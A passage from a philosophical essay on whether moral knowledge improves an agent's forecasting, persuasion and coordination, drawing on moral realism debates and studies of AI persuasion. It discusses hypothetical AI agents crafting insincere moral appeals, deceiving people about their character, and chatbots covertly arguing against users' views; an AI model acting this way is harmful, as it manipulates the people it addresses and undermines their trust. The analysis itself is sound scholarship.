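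This is a good objection in the case of a forecaster. No agent could predict a bakery's orders by tracking particles, so any agent will need to reason about what the baker believes and wants. It might need moral terms for the same reason, if no other terms could summarize the details as well.

Cline gives a reason to doubt this. He notes that the most convincing moral explanations use thick words, as in "honesty engenders trust" or "kindness encourages friendship". He relies on Väyrynen's view that such words are not evaluative in meaning, and that listeners infer the speaker's approval or disapproval from the conversation and shared values. If so, these explanations cite ordinary facts about how people behave. Only explanations that use words like "good" and "right" would still be moral, and those explanations are the least convincing. Many philosophers disagree with Väyrynen and think that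 approval is part of what "honest" means.

The merchant can test the idea without settling what "honest" means. He knows that one of his clerks always gives the right change and admits her mistakes, so he expects customers to trust her. If a philosopher proves that her honesty is morally good, he has no reason to expect them to trust her more. Leiter would say that customers trust her because they think she is honest. That is true in her first week, when they might trust a well-mannered swindler just as much. Over several years her actual honesty matters too, because customers count their change. An agent that predicted only what people thought of her today would miss this, but could correct the mistake by checking the till.

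### Unrest that nobody blames on injustice

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton makes the most developed case that moral facts can affect people who don't notice them. He begins with a roof that has collapsed under snow. Someone explains that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights but were only two-by-sixes. This explanation is good despite its "ought" because we can say instead that a roof of that design needs two-by-eights to hold up that much snow. Railton thinks some moral explanations work similarly.

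On Railton's theory, an arrangement is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. People's interests are what would actually be good for them, which may differ from what they want. A society that ignores a group's interests departs from this standard, and Railton argues that it then has a potential for unrest, much as an underbuilt roof has a potential for collapse. Unrest can start even if everyone believes the society is just, because the neglected group may still lose morale, become alienated and stop respecting the authorities. If its members later decide that the society is unjust, their discontent helps to explain that change of mind.

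So Railton gives a strong reason not to rely only on surveys of moral opinion. But premise 3 also allows the pure predictor to use other non-moral facts, including facts about what is good or bad for the neglected group. On Railton's theory, the injustice consists in how the society treats that group's interests. An agent that measured this treatment would have the predictive information even if it never called the treatment unjust.

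Railton also describes when neglect does not lead to unrest. The group may have learned to want very little, or may be too scattered or frightened to organize. Children and future generations cannot organize at all. And long-suffering groups often rebel only when someone takes away a customary right. A village might pay ruinous rents for generations and then riot because the landlord has stopped it from gathering fallen grain. A forecaster who watched for changes in customary rights might predict unrest better than one who knew exactly how unjust the rents were.

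Railton therefore expects only an uneven tendency, over the long run and in favorable conditions, for societies to take account of groups that can organize. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history, was extraordinarily brutal and lasted for hundreds of years. An observer in its early days who knew that it was wrong, and expected such a great wrong to cause its own collapse, would not have lived to see that happen.

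In his 1997 essay *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, Joshua Cohen argues that slavery's injustice is part of the reason it ended. Michael Blake (2012), reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, summarizes the argument as follows. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the material wellbeing, autonomy and dignity of slaves. On this account, the same conflict led slaves to resist, at great cost to their owners, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds.

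Blake doubts that anyone could have used this to make a forecast. People are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just, so he worries that knowing an institution is unjust may be almost no help in predicting whether it will survive. His example is economic inequality in the United States, which he considers unjust. Many Americans with low incomes vote against policies that would reduce it, and in a 2011 poll most Americans did not find it morally troubling. He adds that it isn't always clear when an institution has ended. Slavery was abolished in name after the Civil War, but much of what made it repugnant came back under Jim Crow.

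Moral opposition can also have little effect on what people do. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the Atlantic slave trade, mentions many people who learned about the trade, saw it as evil and did nothing. If anyone knows moral facts, these people knew one. To predict that they would do nothing, an agent would have had to know what they would have had to give up to act and whether anyone had asked them to.

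The moral theory that best predicts what people will do may be false. Railton concedes that his historical evidence is too general to favor his own account of rightness over others close to it. His theory is roughly utilitarian, so it allows a large loss to a few people if the gains to others are large enough. But as the blog post *Normative Explanations* (2007) points out, people are selfish, and those few may rebel anyway. An egalitarian measure, which gives more weight to how each person fares, would probably predict stability better. The post adds that this is no reason to accept egalitarianism as a moral theory. A pure predictor can use whichever measure works, whereas an agent that knew utilitarianism to be true and based its measure of unrest on it would make worse forecasts.

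### What moral facts could add

Supervenience makes it possible to state premise 3 more exactly. Let O be an outcome, such as a revolt next year. Let N be all the non-moral facts up to now, and M the moral facts that they settle. By supervenience, N fixes M. Therefore

P(O | N, M) = P(O | N).

An agent that knew N would gain nothing by learning M, even if injustice were the main cause of revolts. For the same reason, someone who knows the length and width of a field gains nothing by learning its area, even if the area determines the harvest.

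M has to leave out moral facts that depend on the future. Suppose evicting a tenant is wrong only because it will cause a riot next year. Anyone who knew this could predict the riot, but it is hard to see how they could know it without predicting the riot first.

No real agent knows every non-moral fact (N). Let K be the part of N that an agent knows. Then P(O | K, M) may well differ from P(O | K), because M can carry information about the facts missing from K. For example, someone who knows only the length of a field can work out its width after learning its area. So the formal argument supports premise 3 for an agent that knows N, but leaves it open to challenge for every agent that could exist.

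An agent could benefit in this way only if it could learn M without first learning the missing facts, and there are few ways to do that. A moral conclusion worked out from K would at most save computing time, like second-hand moral knowledge. The agent could instead ask a traveler whether the evictions in some town are unjust, but a pure predictor could ask him too. If the predictor knew which evictions he tends to call unjust, it could infer much the same things about the town from his answer. The agent with moral knowledge would have a clear advantage only if it could sense that the evictions were unjust without knowing what had happened. Even philosophers who believe in moral intuition usually think that we have to know about a case before we can judge it.

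Moral principles might be useful in a different way, by suggesting what to investigate. Many realists think that basic moral principles would be true whatever happened, so learning one doesn't rule out any possible course of events. The same is true of theorems in trigonometry, but a surveyor who knows them can measure a hill much faster than one who doesn't. Similarly, someone trying to predict a revolt who knew that everyone's interests matter equally might think to ask about the herders whom the officials had forgotten. An agent could also get this advantage by studying who took part in past revolts.

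### Forty calm provinces

An invented example shows how much a moral label could be worth. An agent advises the ruler of forty provinces, who wants to spend as little as possible. The agent has surveyed moral opinion in every province, and people are equally calm everywhere and think their officials are fair. But in twenty provinces the officials have systematically ignored the interests of the herders, who grew up believing that other people's needs come first. The chance of a revolt this year is 40% in those provinces and 5% in the others. A revolt costs 60. Prevention costs 10 per province and always works.

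If the agent has only the surveys, it can't tell the provinces apart. It knows from past experience that provinces with surveys like these revolt 22.5% of the time, so doing nothing would cost an average of 0.225 × 60 = 13.5 per province. Prevention costs 10 per province, so the agent pays for it everywhere.

Now suppose the agent also has accurate data on whose interests the officials consider. In the twenty provinces where they ignore the herders, doing nothing would cost 0.40 × 60 = 24 on average, so the agent pays 10 for prevention. In the other twenty, doing nothing would cost 0.05 × 60 = 3 on average, so the agent takes the risk. The average cost falls to (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5.

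Finally, someone who knows the moral facts tells the agent that the twenty provinces with neglected herders are unjust and the others are not. The agent already treats the two groups differently, so its actions don't change, and the average cost is still 6.5.

If the agent had received the label before the data on interests, the label alone would have reduced the average cost from 10 to 6.5. The label would also help if the data were unreliable. Suppose the data are right about only 80% of the provinces of each kind. They then point to twenty provinces, sixteen of which actually have neglected herders, and the agent pays for prevention in all twenty. It takes the risk in the other twenty, where the average cost is 7.2 because four of them are dangerous.

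| What the agent has besides the surveys | Where it pays for prevention | Average cost per province |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 40 provinces | 10 |
| Accurate data on interests | The 20 with neglected herders | 6.5 |
| Correct moral labels | The same 20 | 6.5 |
| Accurate data and correct labels | The same 20 | 6.5 |
| Data that are right 80% of the time | The 20 that the data point to | 8.6 |
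| The same data and correct labels | The 20 with neglected herders | 6.5 |

So a correct moral label can be worth up to 3.5 per province to an agent that lacks good data. But whoever supplied the label must have found out which provinces were unjust, presumably by learning how the officials treated the herders. The agent could have paid that person for the information about the officials and ignored the label.

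The example also assumes that the unjust provinces are exactly the dangerous ones. Suppose that in ten of the other provinces the officials neglect orphans, who can't revolt. Those provinces are also unjust, but their chance of revolt is still 5%. An agent with only the labels would see thirty unjust provinces with an average risk of about 28%, and would pay for prevention in all of them. Its average cost would rise to 8.25, while an agent that knew about the herders would still pay 6.5.

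Both agents also need to know the two rates of revolt, which they can learn only from experience. Someone could be certain that the officials ought not to ignore the herders and still not know whether the risk of a revolt was 40% or 4%. None of these calculations depends on whether the officials prevent a revolt by giving the herders a fair share of the pasture or by sending soldiers to watch them.

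### Forecasting moral opinion a century ahead

Moral knowledge is more likely to be useful for predictions over longer periods, because an agent knows few of the relevant facts about the distant future. Suppose that mathematicians in 1900 were evenly divided over a conjecture. A person who knew that the conjecture was true would have made a better forecast of what mathematicians would believe in 2000 than a person with a perfect poll of opinion in 1900, because mathematicians tend to find proofs and accept them. If moral opinion also tends towards the truth, an agent that knows the moral truth knows something about how opinion will change.

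Martin Luther King said that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends towards justice. According to *Moral Explanations*, this can be read as the claim that societies tend towards more just institutions because those institutions are just. Michael Huemer argues for a similar view from the historical record. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) summarizes Huemer's argument. For centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal about slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and much else. This has happened too fast for biological evolution to explain, and on too many issues to be a series of cultural accidents. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is true and people have gradually been discovering this.

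Cofnas thinks that self-interest and empathy can explain the same trend. He thinks dominant males once ruled early human bands, as they do chimpanzee groups, until the other men joined forces and overthrew them. All the nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed refuse to let one man give another orders. Farming later supported much larger populations, which needed leaders and could field armies, and these hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed the foragers. Most people in them still disliked being bullied and resisted when they could, but overthrowing a king with an army is much harder than restraining one strong man, so progress was slow.

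When one group wins better treatment, others often demand it too. Cofnas doubts that such groups are discovering a moral truth, because the first group often fails to apply that truth to anyone else. The American colonists, for example, declared that all men were created equal but kept their slaves. As societies become richer and better policed, people also become less used to violence and more easily upset by it, so empathy has more influence on their moral opinions.

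A realist could say that empathy is how people perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas replies that natural selection explains empathy without appealing to moral truth, since empathy led our ancestors to help relatives and others who might return the favor. A forecaster doesn't have to settle the hard question of whether this explanation discredits our moral beliefs. If self-interest and empathy produce the trend, a pure predictor can forecast it by studying them, even if empathy also reveals moral truths.

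Cofnas says that his account and Huemer's make largely the same predictions about whether societies will converge on liberal values. Their predictions might differ about people who have no power and get little sympathy. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6% thought it spent too little, although aid was less than 1% of the federal budget. If the needs of foreigners matter as much as those of fellow citizens, and Huemer is right about why opinion changes, someone who knew this moral fact would have a reason to expect more generous opinions in a hundred years. An agent that followed Cofnas would first want to know whether Americans would have more contact with foreigners, and whether foreigners would have any new way to press their claims.

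Concern for animals is a partial test, because animals can't organize or protest, but Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell point out that societies have become more concerned about them. An agent that considered only which groups could fight for better treatment would not have predicted this, but one that also considered empathy might have. To show that moral knowledge improves forecasts, a realist would need cases in which opinion moved towards the truth without any influence from self-interest, empathy or other causes that a pure predictor could study. Huemer's list of liberal reforms does not clearly include any such cases.

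Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the right trend. In 1750, European states had been acquiring colonies for about three centuries, and an observer who thought that history was moving towards the moral truth could have concluded that colonialism was part of that progress. Someone who knew that colonialism was wrong would have avoided this mistake. But if he had predicted that opinion would soon turn against it, he would have been wrong for most of the next two centuries.

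Philosophers who study moral progress disagree about whether moral truth does much to explain it. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the shift towards liberal values fits anti-realism better than realism. *The dynamics of moral progress* uses the example of the abolition of slavery to argue that progress comes mainly from changes in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are in a position to know. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, say that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. If it doesn't, the comparison with mathematics fails, because mathematicians change their minds when someone shows them a proof.

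If moral reasoning does have some influence, a pure predictor would have to forecast which moral arguments people will eventually accept, including arguments nobody has thought of yet. An agent that could recognize sound moral arguments could make this forecast more easily, if people tend to accept sound arguments in the end. Moral knowledge seems most likely to improve a forecast in this case. But the advantage might take generations to appear, so it would be of little use to a merchant who has to decide before spring whether to keep his promise to a bakery.

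## Persuading and deceiving people without moral knowledge

Some uses of moral language seem to take more than foresight. A preacher who talks two families out of a feud, for example, appears to draw on her knowledge of right and wrong. But premise 1 of the no-cost argument says that success in dealing with people requires only predicting their responses and acting on the predictions, which implies that she doesn't need that knowledge. If an agent without moral knowledge would make a poor preacher even though it could foresee how every listener would react to every sermon, premise 1 is false.

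### Four steps in a moral appeal

Suppose the flour merchant wants to dam a stream above the hill town to power a new mill, and the townspeople must vote on it. His agent first has to find out what they value. From old speeches and letters, it learns that they care more about keeping their word than about cheap bread. This is knowledge of moral judgments, and language models pick up some of it without special teaching. Yu and colleagues found that internal patterns for concerns like loyalty and care form while a model learns to predict ordinary text, before its developers train it to follow instructions.

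Next, the agent needs a way to connect the dam to what the townspeople value. It discovers that the town's founders promised a mill to every family that settled there, and that nobody ever built one. The merchant can now present the dam as a way to keep the founders' promise. The agent only needs to know whether the voters will think a promise made by their great-grandparents binds them, not whether it actually does.

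The agent also has to predict objections, which it can do without moral knowledge by working out who would lose something and which voters would mind. A person's conscience may help her realize, before anyone complains, that the dam would leave a family downstream without water in August, but the agent can find this family too. It might miss the herders who water their animals at the stream once a year, if they can't vote and no voter ever thinks of them. That would be a serious omission for someone deciding whether the dam is right, but it wouldn't change the result of the vote.

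Finally, the merchant has to appear sincere, because the vote depends on whether the townspeople believe he respects promises. If he has recently broken his promise to the bakery, they will react badly to a speech about keeping the founders' word, and the agent should have counted this as a reason not to break the promise.

The agent can complete every step without knowing whether the dam is right. But this is only a hypothetical example of how persuasion could work, and real audiences might sense that something is missing from a moral argument whose author doesn't believe it.

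### Arguments fitted to the audience's values

Psychologists have tested the second step as moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to its opponents' values. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, began by asking 93 American liberals to write an argument that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Writers whose arguments worked could win a $50 bonus. Even so, 74% appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly, such as fairness, and only 9% to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty. About a third contradicted conservative values in their arguments. When 84 conservatives tried to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

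Feinberg and Willer then wrote reframed arguments themselves and tested them on readers. Liberals who read that the military helps poor people overcome inequality supported military spending about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than liberals who read that it unites the nation and makes it great. Conservatives who read an article describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than those who read about equal rights and those who read about the history of skiing. The skiing comparison suggests that the patriotic article increased support, and did not do better only because the equal-rights article annoyed people.

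The researchers chose a value for each article and expressed it with words from a dictionary of moral terms. The articles could therefore work whether or not their writers held those values, as we would expect from premise 1.

People's own convictions may even get in the way of persuading others. "Moral reframing is not intuitive to people," Willer told Stanford News (2015). He and Feinberg suggest that strong convictions make people less able and less willing to argue from someone else's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) studied willingness separately by giving 249 American liberals two ready-made messages about the environment and asking which they would present to conservatives. Most (73%) chose the message with conservative values because they thought it would work better. Those who refused it tended to say they wanted to be true to their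 own beliefs. Participants generally felt the liberal message had more integrity, even when they had chosen the other one.

A pure predictor would have no such qualms, but neither would an optimizer that knew the moral facts and was unmoved by them. Both would choose whichever message worked. People hesitate to do this because they are attached to their values, so moral ignorance itself is not an advantage.

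Moral reframing has worked in some experiments but not in others. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, conservatives who read that Donald Trump was disloyal supported him less than those who read that he was unfair, and a fairness argument worked better than a loyalty argument in turning liberals against Hillary Clinton. But in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on environmental messages, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, and found that framing the messages in conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Feinberg and Willer have said that some failures may come from badly constructed messages. This may be true, but it is hard to refute, since anyone can call a message badly constructed after it has failed.

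### What makes AI systems persuasive

Persuasion does not seem to depend heavily on moral insight. If it did, AI systems should be most persuasive when they make moral appeals well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Models told to use moral reframing did worse than both.

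Giving the models information about a participant's attitudes, or training them on such information, didn't help much either, adding 0.4 points on average. Argyle (2025) also found that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. The models may have been bad at reframing and tailoring, but it also seems that a persuader can change people's political opinions without making much use of their moral values, let alone moral facts.

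More recent models can persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points.

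Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, with about 50 words per message instead of nearly 300.

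Slowing the AI down cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was wrong.

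Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. Nineteen of them moved opinion by 5.9 points less than the AI did. In a separate test, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The debaters and canvassers have ordinary moral knowledge if anyone does, but the coached debaters still didn't beat an AI that wrote at their speed. This is weak evidence that moral knowledge adds little to political persuasion. The evidence is weak because the models may have moral knowledge too, or may have made up for lacking it in other ways, perhaps with more factual knowledge.

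The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

An agent trying to influence people secretly may also find that they rarely bring up the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point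 on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Velez and his colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies. Moral knowledge would not obviously help a chatbot get people to listen, since an agent that knew whether the economic policy was just would still have to wait for someone to mention it.

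### Moral advice that people find convincing

Political opinions often depend on facts, so moral advice may be a better test. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times's "Ethicist" column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

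The raters had no independent way to check which advice was morally correct, so when they rated advice as correct, they were reporting that it agreed with their own judgment or had persuaded them. An agent could therefore get high ratings just by being good at predicting people's judgments. Appiah might even get lower ratings for telling raters something true that they didn't want to hear.

Style matters too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations more highly than those of university undergraduates, without knowing which were which. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to how the answers were written.

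*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue and still influenced the people who read it. The contradictory answers could not both be right, so at least some of this influence did not depend on the advice being right.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of moral knowledge, because none compares two persuaders that differ only in whether they know right from wrong. Nobody knows how to build such a pair, or how to check that one of them lacks the knowledge.

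### Deceiving people about one's character

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The merchant's speech about the dam falls somewhere between the two. The founders did make their promise, and the townspeople can decide for themselves whether it matters. But the merchant doesn't care about the promise himself, so he deceives them about what kind of man he is.

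Someone who wants to deceive people about his character has to know what they would take as evidence of good character. That depends on their moral opinions, which may be mistaken. For example, a newcomer to a port town who refuses to join in a cruel trick on a foreigner is doing the right thing, but his neighbors will think he is self-righteous.

A kind person doesn't have to keep working out what a kind person would do, which gives her an advantage over a pretender, but this advantage comes from her motives rather than her moral knowledge. If two optimizers both want to swindle a bakery, the one that understands why swindling is wrong has to pretend just as much as the one that doesn't. Psychopaths may know perfectly well that what they do is wrong, so although people often cite them as proof that someone can charm others without caring about them, they may not show that someone can do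 it without moral knowledge.

A capable AI system may need to do little to make people think it is moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants, who generally expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral. In several of the studies, participants read about an imaginary AI or a man, described as either very intelligent or not. In others, a breakthrough suddenly made the AI or the man much more intelligent.

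Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding why people call things wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and treat them fairly. They did this because participants might have meant only that a clever agent would know more about moral norms, which is a reasonable expectation. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to have better motives.

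In one study, participants expected the breakthrough to improve the AI's moral motivation about twice as much as Tom's. It also raised their trust in the AI by about two points on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed their trust in Tom. If people respond to real systems in this way, an agent could win some trust by being good at its job, without moral knowledge or even a moral vocabulary.

In the last study, however, which asked directly how a jump in intelligence would change an agent, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They were also judging short descriptions of imaginary agents, and might have changed their minds after dealing with a real one. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* found that people preferred AI-generated ethical advice more after seeing how good it was, but discounted it when they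 learned that an AI had written it.

A good first impression does not last if an agent's conduct contradicts it. People detect deceivers by comparing their words with their actions over time and by telling each other what they have noticed. Developers can also test an AI system in many situations and examine its internal activity. These checks can expose a gap between an agent's stated and actual aims. But a swindler who knows that swindling is wrong also misstates his aims, so moral ignorance does not by itself make an agent easier to detect.

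Moral ignorance would make detection easier if it caused mistakes. Suppose a fire destroys the bakery, and the baker's rivals ask the merchant to sell them the flour he has set aside for her. If he misjudged how a decent merchant would respond, people might become suspicious of him. But that mistake would be a failure to predict what people expect of a decent merchant, so it would count against premise 2, not premise 1.

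### Audiences that reflect carefully

Participants in the persuasion experiments usually had only a few minutes to think. The townspeople might instead appoint a panel of judges to spend a month on the dam question, checking every premise and inviting opponents to attack the merchant's case. Suppose these judges are persuaded only by sound moral arguments, meaning valid arguments with true premises. An agent that can't tell sound moral arguments from unsound ones would seem to be like a man trying to convince a room of mathematicians without knowing any mathematics. He could repeat other people's proofs, but he could hardly expect to find a new one.

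This objection applies even to an agent that makes excellent forecasts, because predicting how the judges would react to an argument is different from coming up with one. If no existing argument for the dam would convince them, the agent has to invent one, and it seems to have no idea what to look for.

The agent is slightly better off than the man among the mathematicians, because it can check whether an argument is valid and whether the premises about water levels and the price of bread are true. It can't check the moral premises, but it can predict which of them the judges would still accept after a month of criticism. It could write many arguments and give the judges the one it predicts is most likely to survive that criticism.

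Hackenburg and colleagues used a simple version of this method in their 2025 study. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI produced at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it helped the leading companies' models much less. The system did not have to judge whether a reply was sound. However, it was predicting people's immediate reactions, which are probably much easier to predict than a panel's verdict after a month.

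When convincing arguments are rare, the agent's forecasts have to be very accurate. Suppose that 10 of its 1,000 candidate arguments would convince the judges. The agent correctly picks 9 of these, but it also wrongly picks 5% of the other 990, or about 50 arguments. An argument chosen at random from its picks would then have a 9 in 59 chance of convincing the judges, or about 15%. If the agent wrongly picked only 0.1% of the unconvincing arguments, the chance would be about 90%. An agent that could recognize a sound moral argument might need fewer candidates and less accurate forecasts about the judges. In that case, a morally ignorant agent would need more time and computing power, at least with audiences like this one.

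There is little evidence that such audiences exist. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models free to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Still, arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. Models told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. An audience that could reject every false claim might hinder a dishonest persuader in a similar way, and one that could reject every false moral premise would hinder it even more.

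Experts don't always scrutinize an AI's suggestions closely either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in statistical analysis an AI assistant that favored one of two defensible options at each of several decisions. A coin flip determined which one it favored. On decisions about the analysis, the specialists followed the assistant 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, and more than half of them considered the final recommendation more their own than the assistant's. The experiment suggests that training and an interest in getting the answer right may not be enough to make people scrutinize an argument closely, though it doesn't show that experts would accept a bad argument, because both options were defensible.

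Even people who reflect on morality for a lifetime disagree about it. Some careful philosophers think it is right to kill one person to save five, and others think it is wrong, so they can't all be responding only to sound arguments. An agent trying to persuade a particular philosopher would benefit from knowing which arguments she finds convincing, and some of those may be unsound. An agent that knew only which arguments were sound might do worse at persuading her than a pure predictor would.

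One could restrict the objection to ideal judges, who accept a moral argument they hear exactly when it is sound. Predicting their verdicts would then mean sorting arguments into sound and unsound ones, and the agent could invent arguments as well as anyone. If it also had good reason to trust the judges, it would gain second-hand moral knowledge.

### Is predicting reflection a moral skill?

Whether such an agent would be morally competent depends partly on what we mean by competence. In Myers and Everett's studies, competence means knowing moral norms and why people hold them, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and being able to explain why an action was right or wrong. An agent that could predict which arguments survive reflection would do well by most of these standards. It could also do much of what Alison Hills expects of someone with moral understanding, because it could produce good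 explanations and apply them to new cases.

Some AI designers have treated prediction as a route to moral expertise. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, meant to advise doctors on problems such as a patient who refuses treatment. For a series of cases, a medical ethicist rated how strongly four duties, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, supported or opposed each possible response, and said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that fitted all her answers and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases.

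If the ethicist is wise, the program will usually give wise advice. But it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, because it needs one right answer for each case. It also can't detect when the ethicist is wrong. If she gives too little weight to the wishes of elderly patients, the program will learn to do the same and become more accurate by its own standard.

A pure predictor that forecasts what people would conclude after reflection could correct many of the ethicist's mistakes, because it can predict that she would change her mind if someone pointed out how she treats elderly patients. But if she had a prejudice that no amount of reflection would remove, the predictor would treat her prejudiced answer as the one to aim for.

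So the ability to predict what people would conclude on reflection is a moral skill in the sense that it can often take the place of moral judgment, but it is not the same as knowing which arguments are good. Suppose that the judges who will decide on the dam all come from the port, and that no argument could convince them that the foreign herders' need for water matters. A pure predictor would leave the herders out of its case. A lawyer who knew that their need mattered might do the same if she only wanted to win, but unlike the predictor, she would know that she had left out a good argument.

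## Coordinating with others and being trusted

A baker who accepts the merchant's promise of a fixed price has to rely on what he will do in February, whereas a voter can accept his speech about the dam and never rely on him again. The baker wants to know whether the merchant's agent would keep the promise if breaking it were more profitable. Even if the agent predicts her doubts perfectly, they may still be justified. Coordination is therefore the hardest case for premise 1 of the no-cost argument, that predicting people's responses and acting on the predictions is enough, because partners respond to what an agent is disposed to do, and predicting their responses doesn't by itself change the agent's dispositions.

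### Conventions and focal points

Some coordination takes no trust, because nobody gains by letting the others down. Suppose two carts meet in a narrow lane. They can pass only if both drivers keep left or both keep right, and neither driver cares which. If the merchant's agent is driving one cart, it should keep left whenever it thinks the other driver is more likely than not to keep left.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed customs like this one. Roughly, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect each other to follow it, although a different regularity would have served them as well. Under this definition, a regularity can be a convention whether or not it is right, or anyone thinks it is. The hill people might believe that God set aside the left side of the road for honest men. The agent would need to know that they keep left and how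 angry they get with people who don't, but it would not need an opinion on whether their belief is true.

People also coordinate when they have no custom to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling described a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each looks for a place that will seem obvious to both, and they may both end up at the lost-and-found desk. Economists call this kind of obvious solution a focal point. It works because both people notice it and expect each other to notice it, even if the reason for choosing it is silly. Michael Bacharach studied games in which two players who can't communicate see, for example, nine identical triangles and a circle, and win a prize if they mark the same shape. They match one time in ten if both pick any shape at random, one time in nine if both pick a random triangle, and every time if both mark the circle.

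Ideas about fairness often supply the focal point. Suppose two strangers who can't talk must each write down how much of $100 they want, and both get nothing if the amounts add up to more than $100. Most people would write $50. Now suppose one stranger is starving and the other is rich, and the just division gives the starving man $80. If he knows this and writes $80 while the rich man writes $50, they both get nothing. A pure predictor in his place would expect the rich man to write $50, so it would also write $50 and get that amount.

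D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that two people who both know what would be best can still fail to work out how to achieve it together. Suppose one footballer is about to pass the ball and another is about to run for it. If both choose the left, they have a fair chance of scoring. If both choose the right, they have a better chance, and if they choose differently, they have none. Clearly, both should choose the right. But a player who asks only which of his own actions will have the best results can conclude only that he should go whichever way the other player goes, and the other player has the same problem. Hodgson used this kind of problem against act-utilitarianism, the view that each person ought to do whatever will have the best consequences. Even if that view were true and both players knew it, they could not work out from it that they should choose the right. They could solve the problem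 by asking what they should do as a team and then each doing his part, but this doesn't require a moral aim, since bank robbers can reason the same way.

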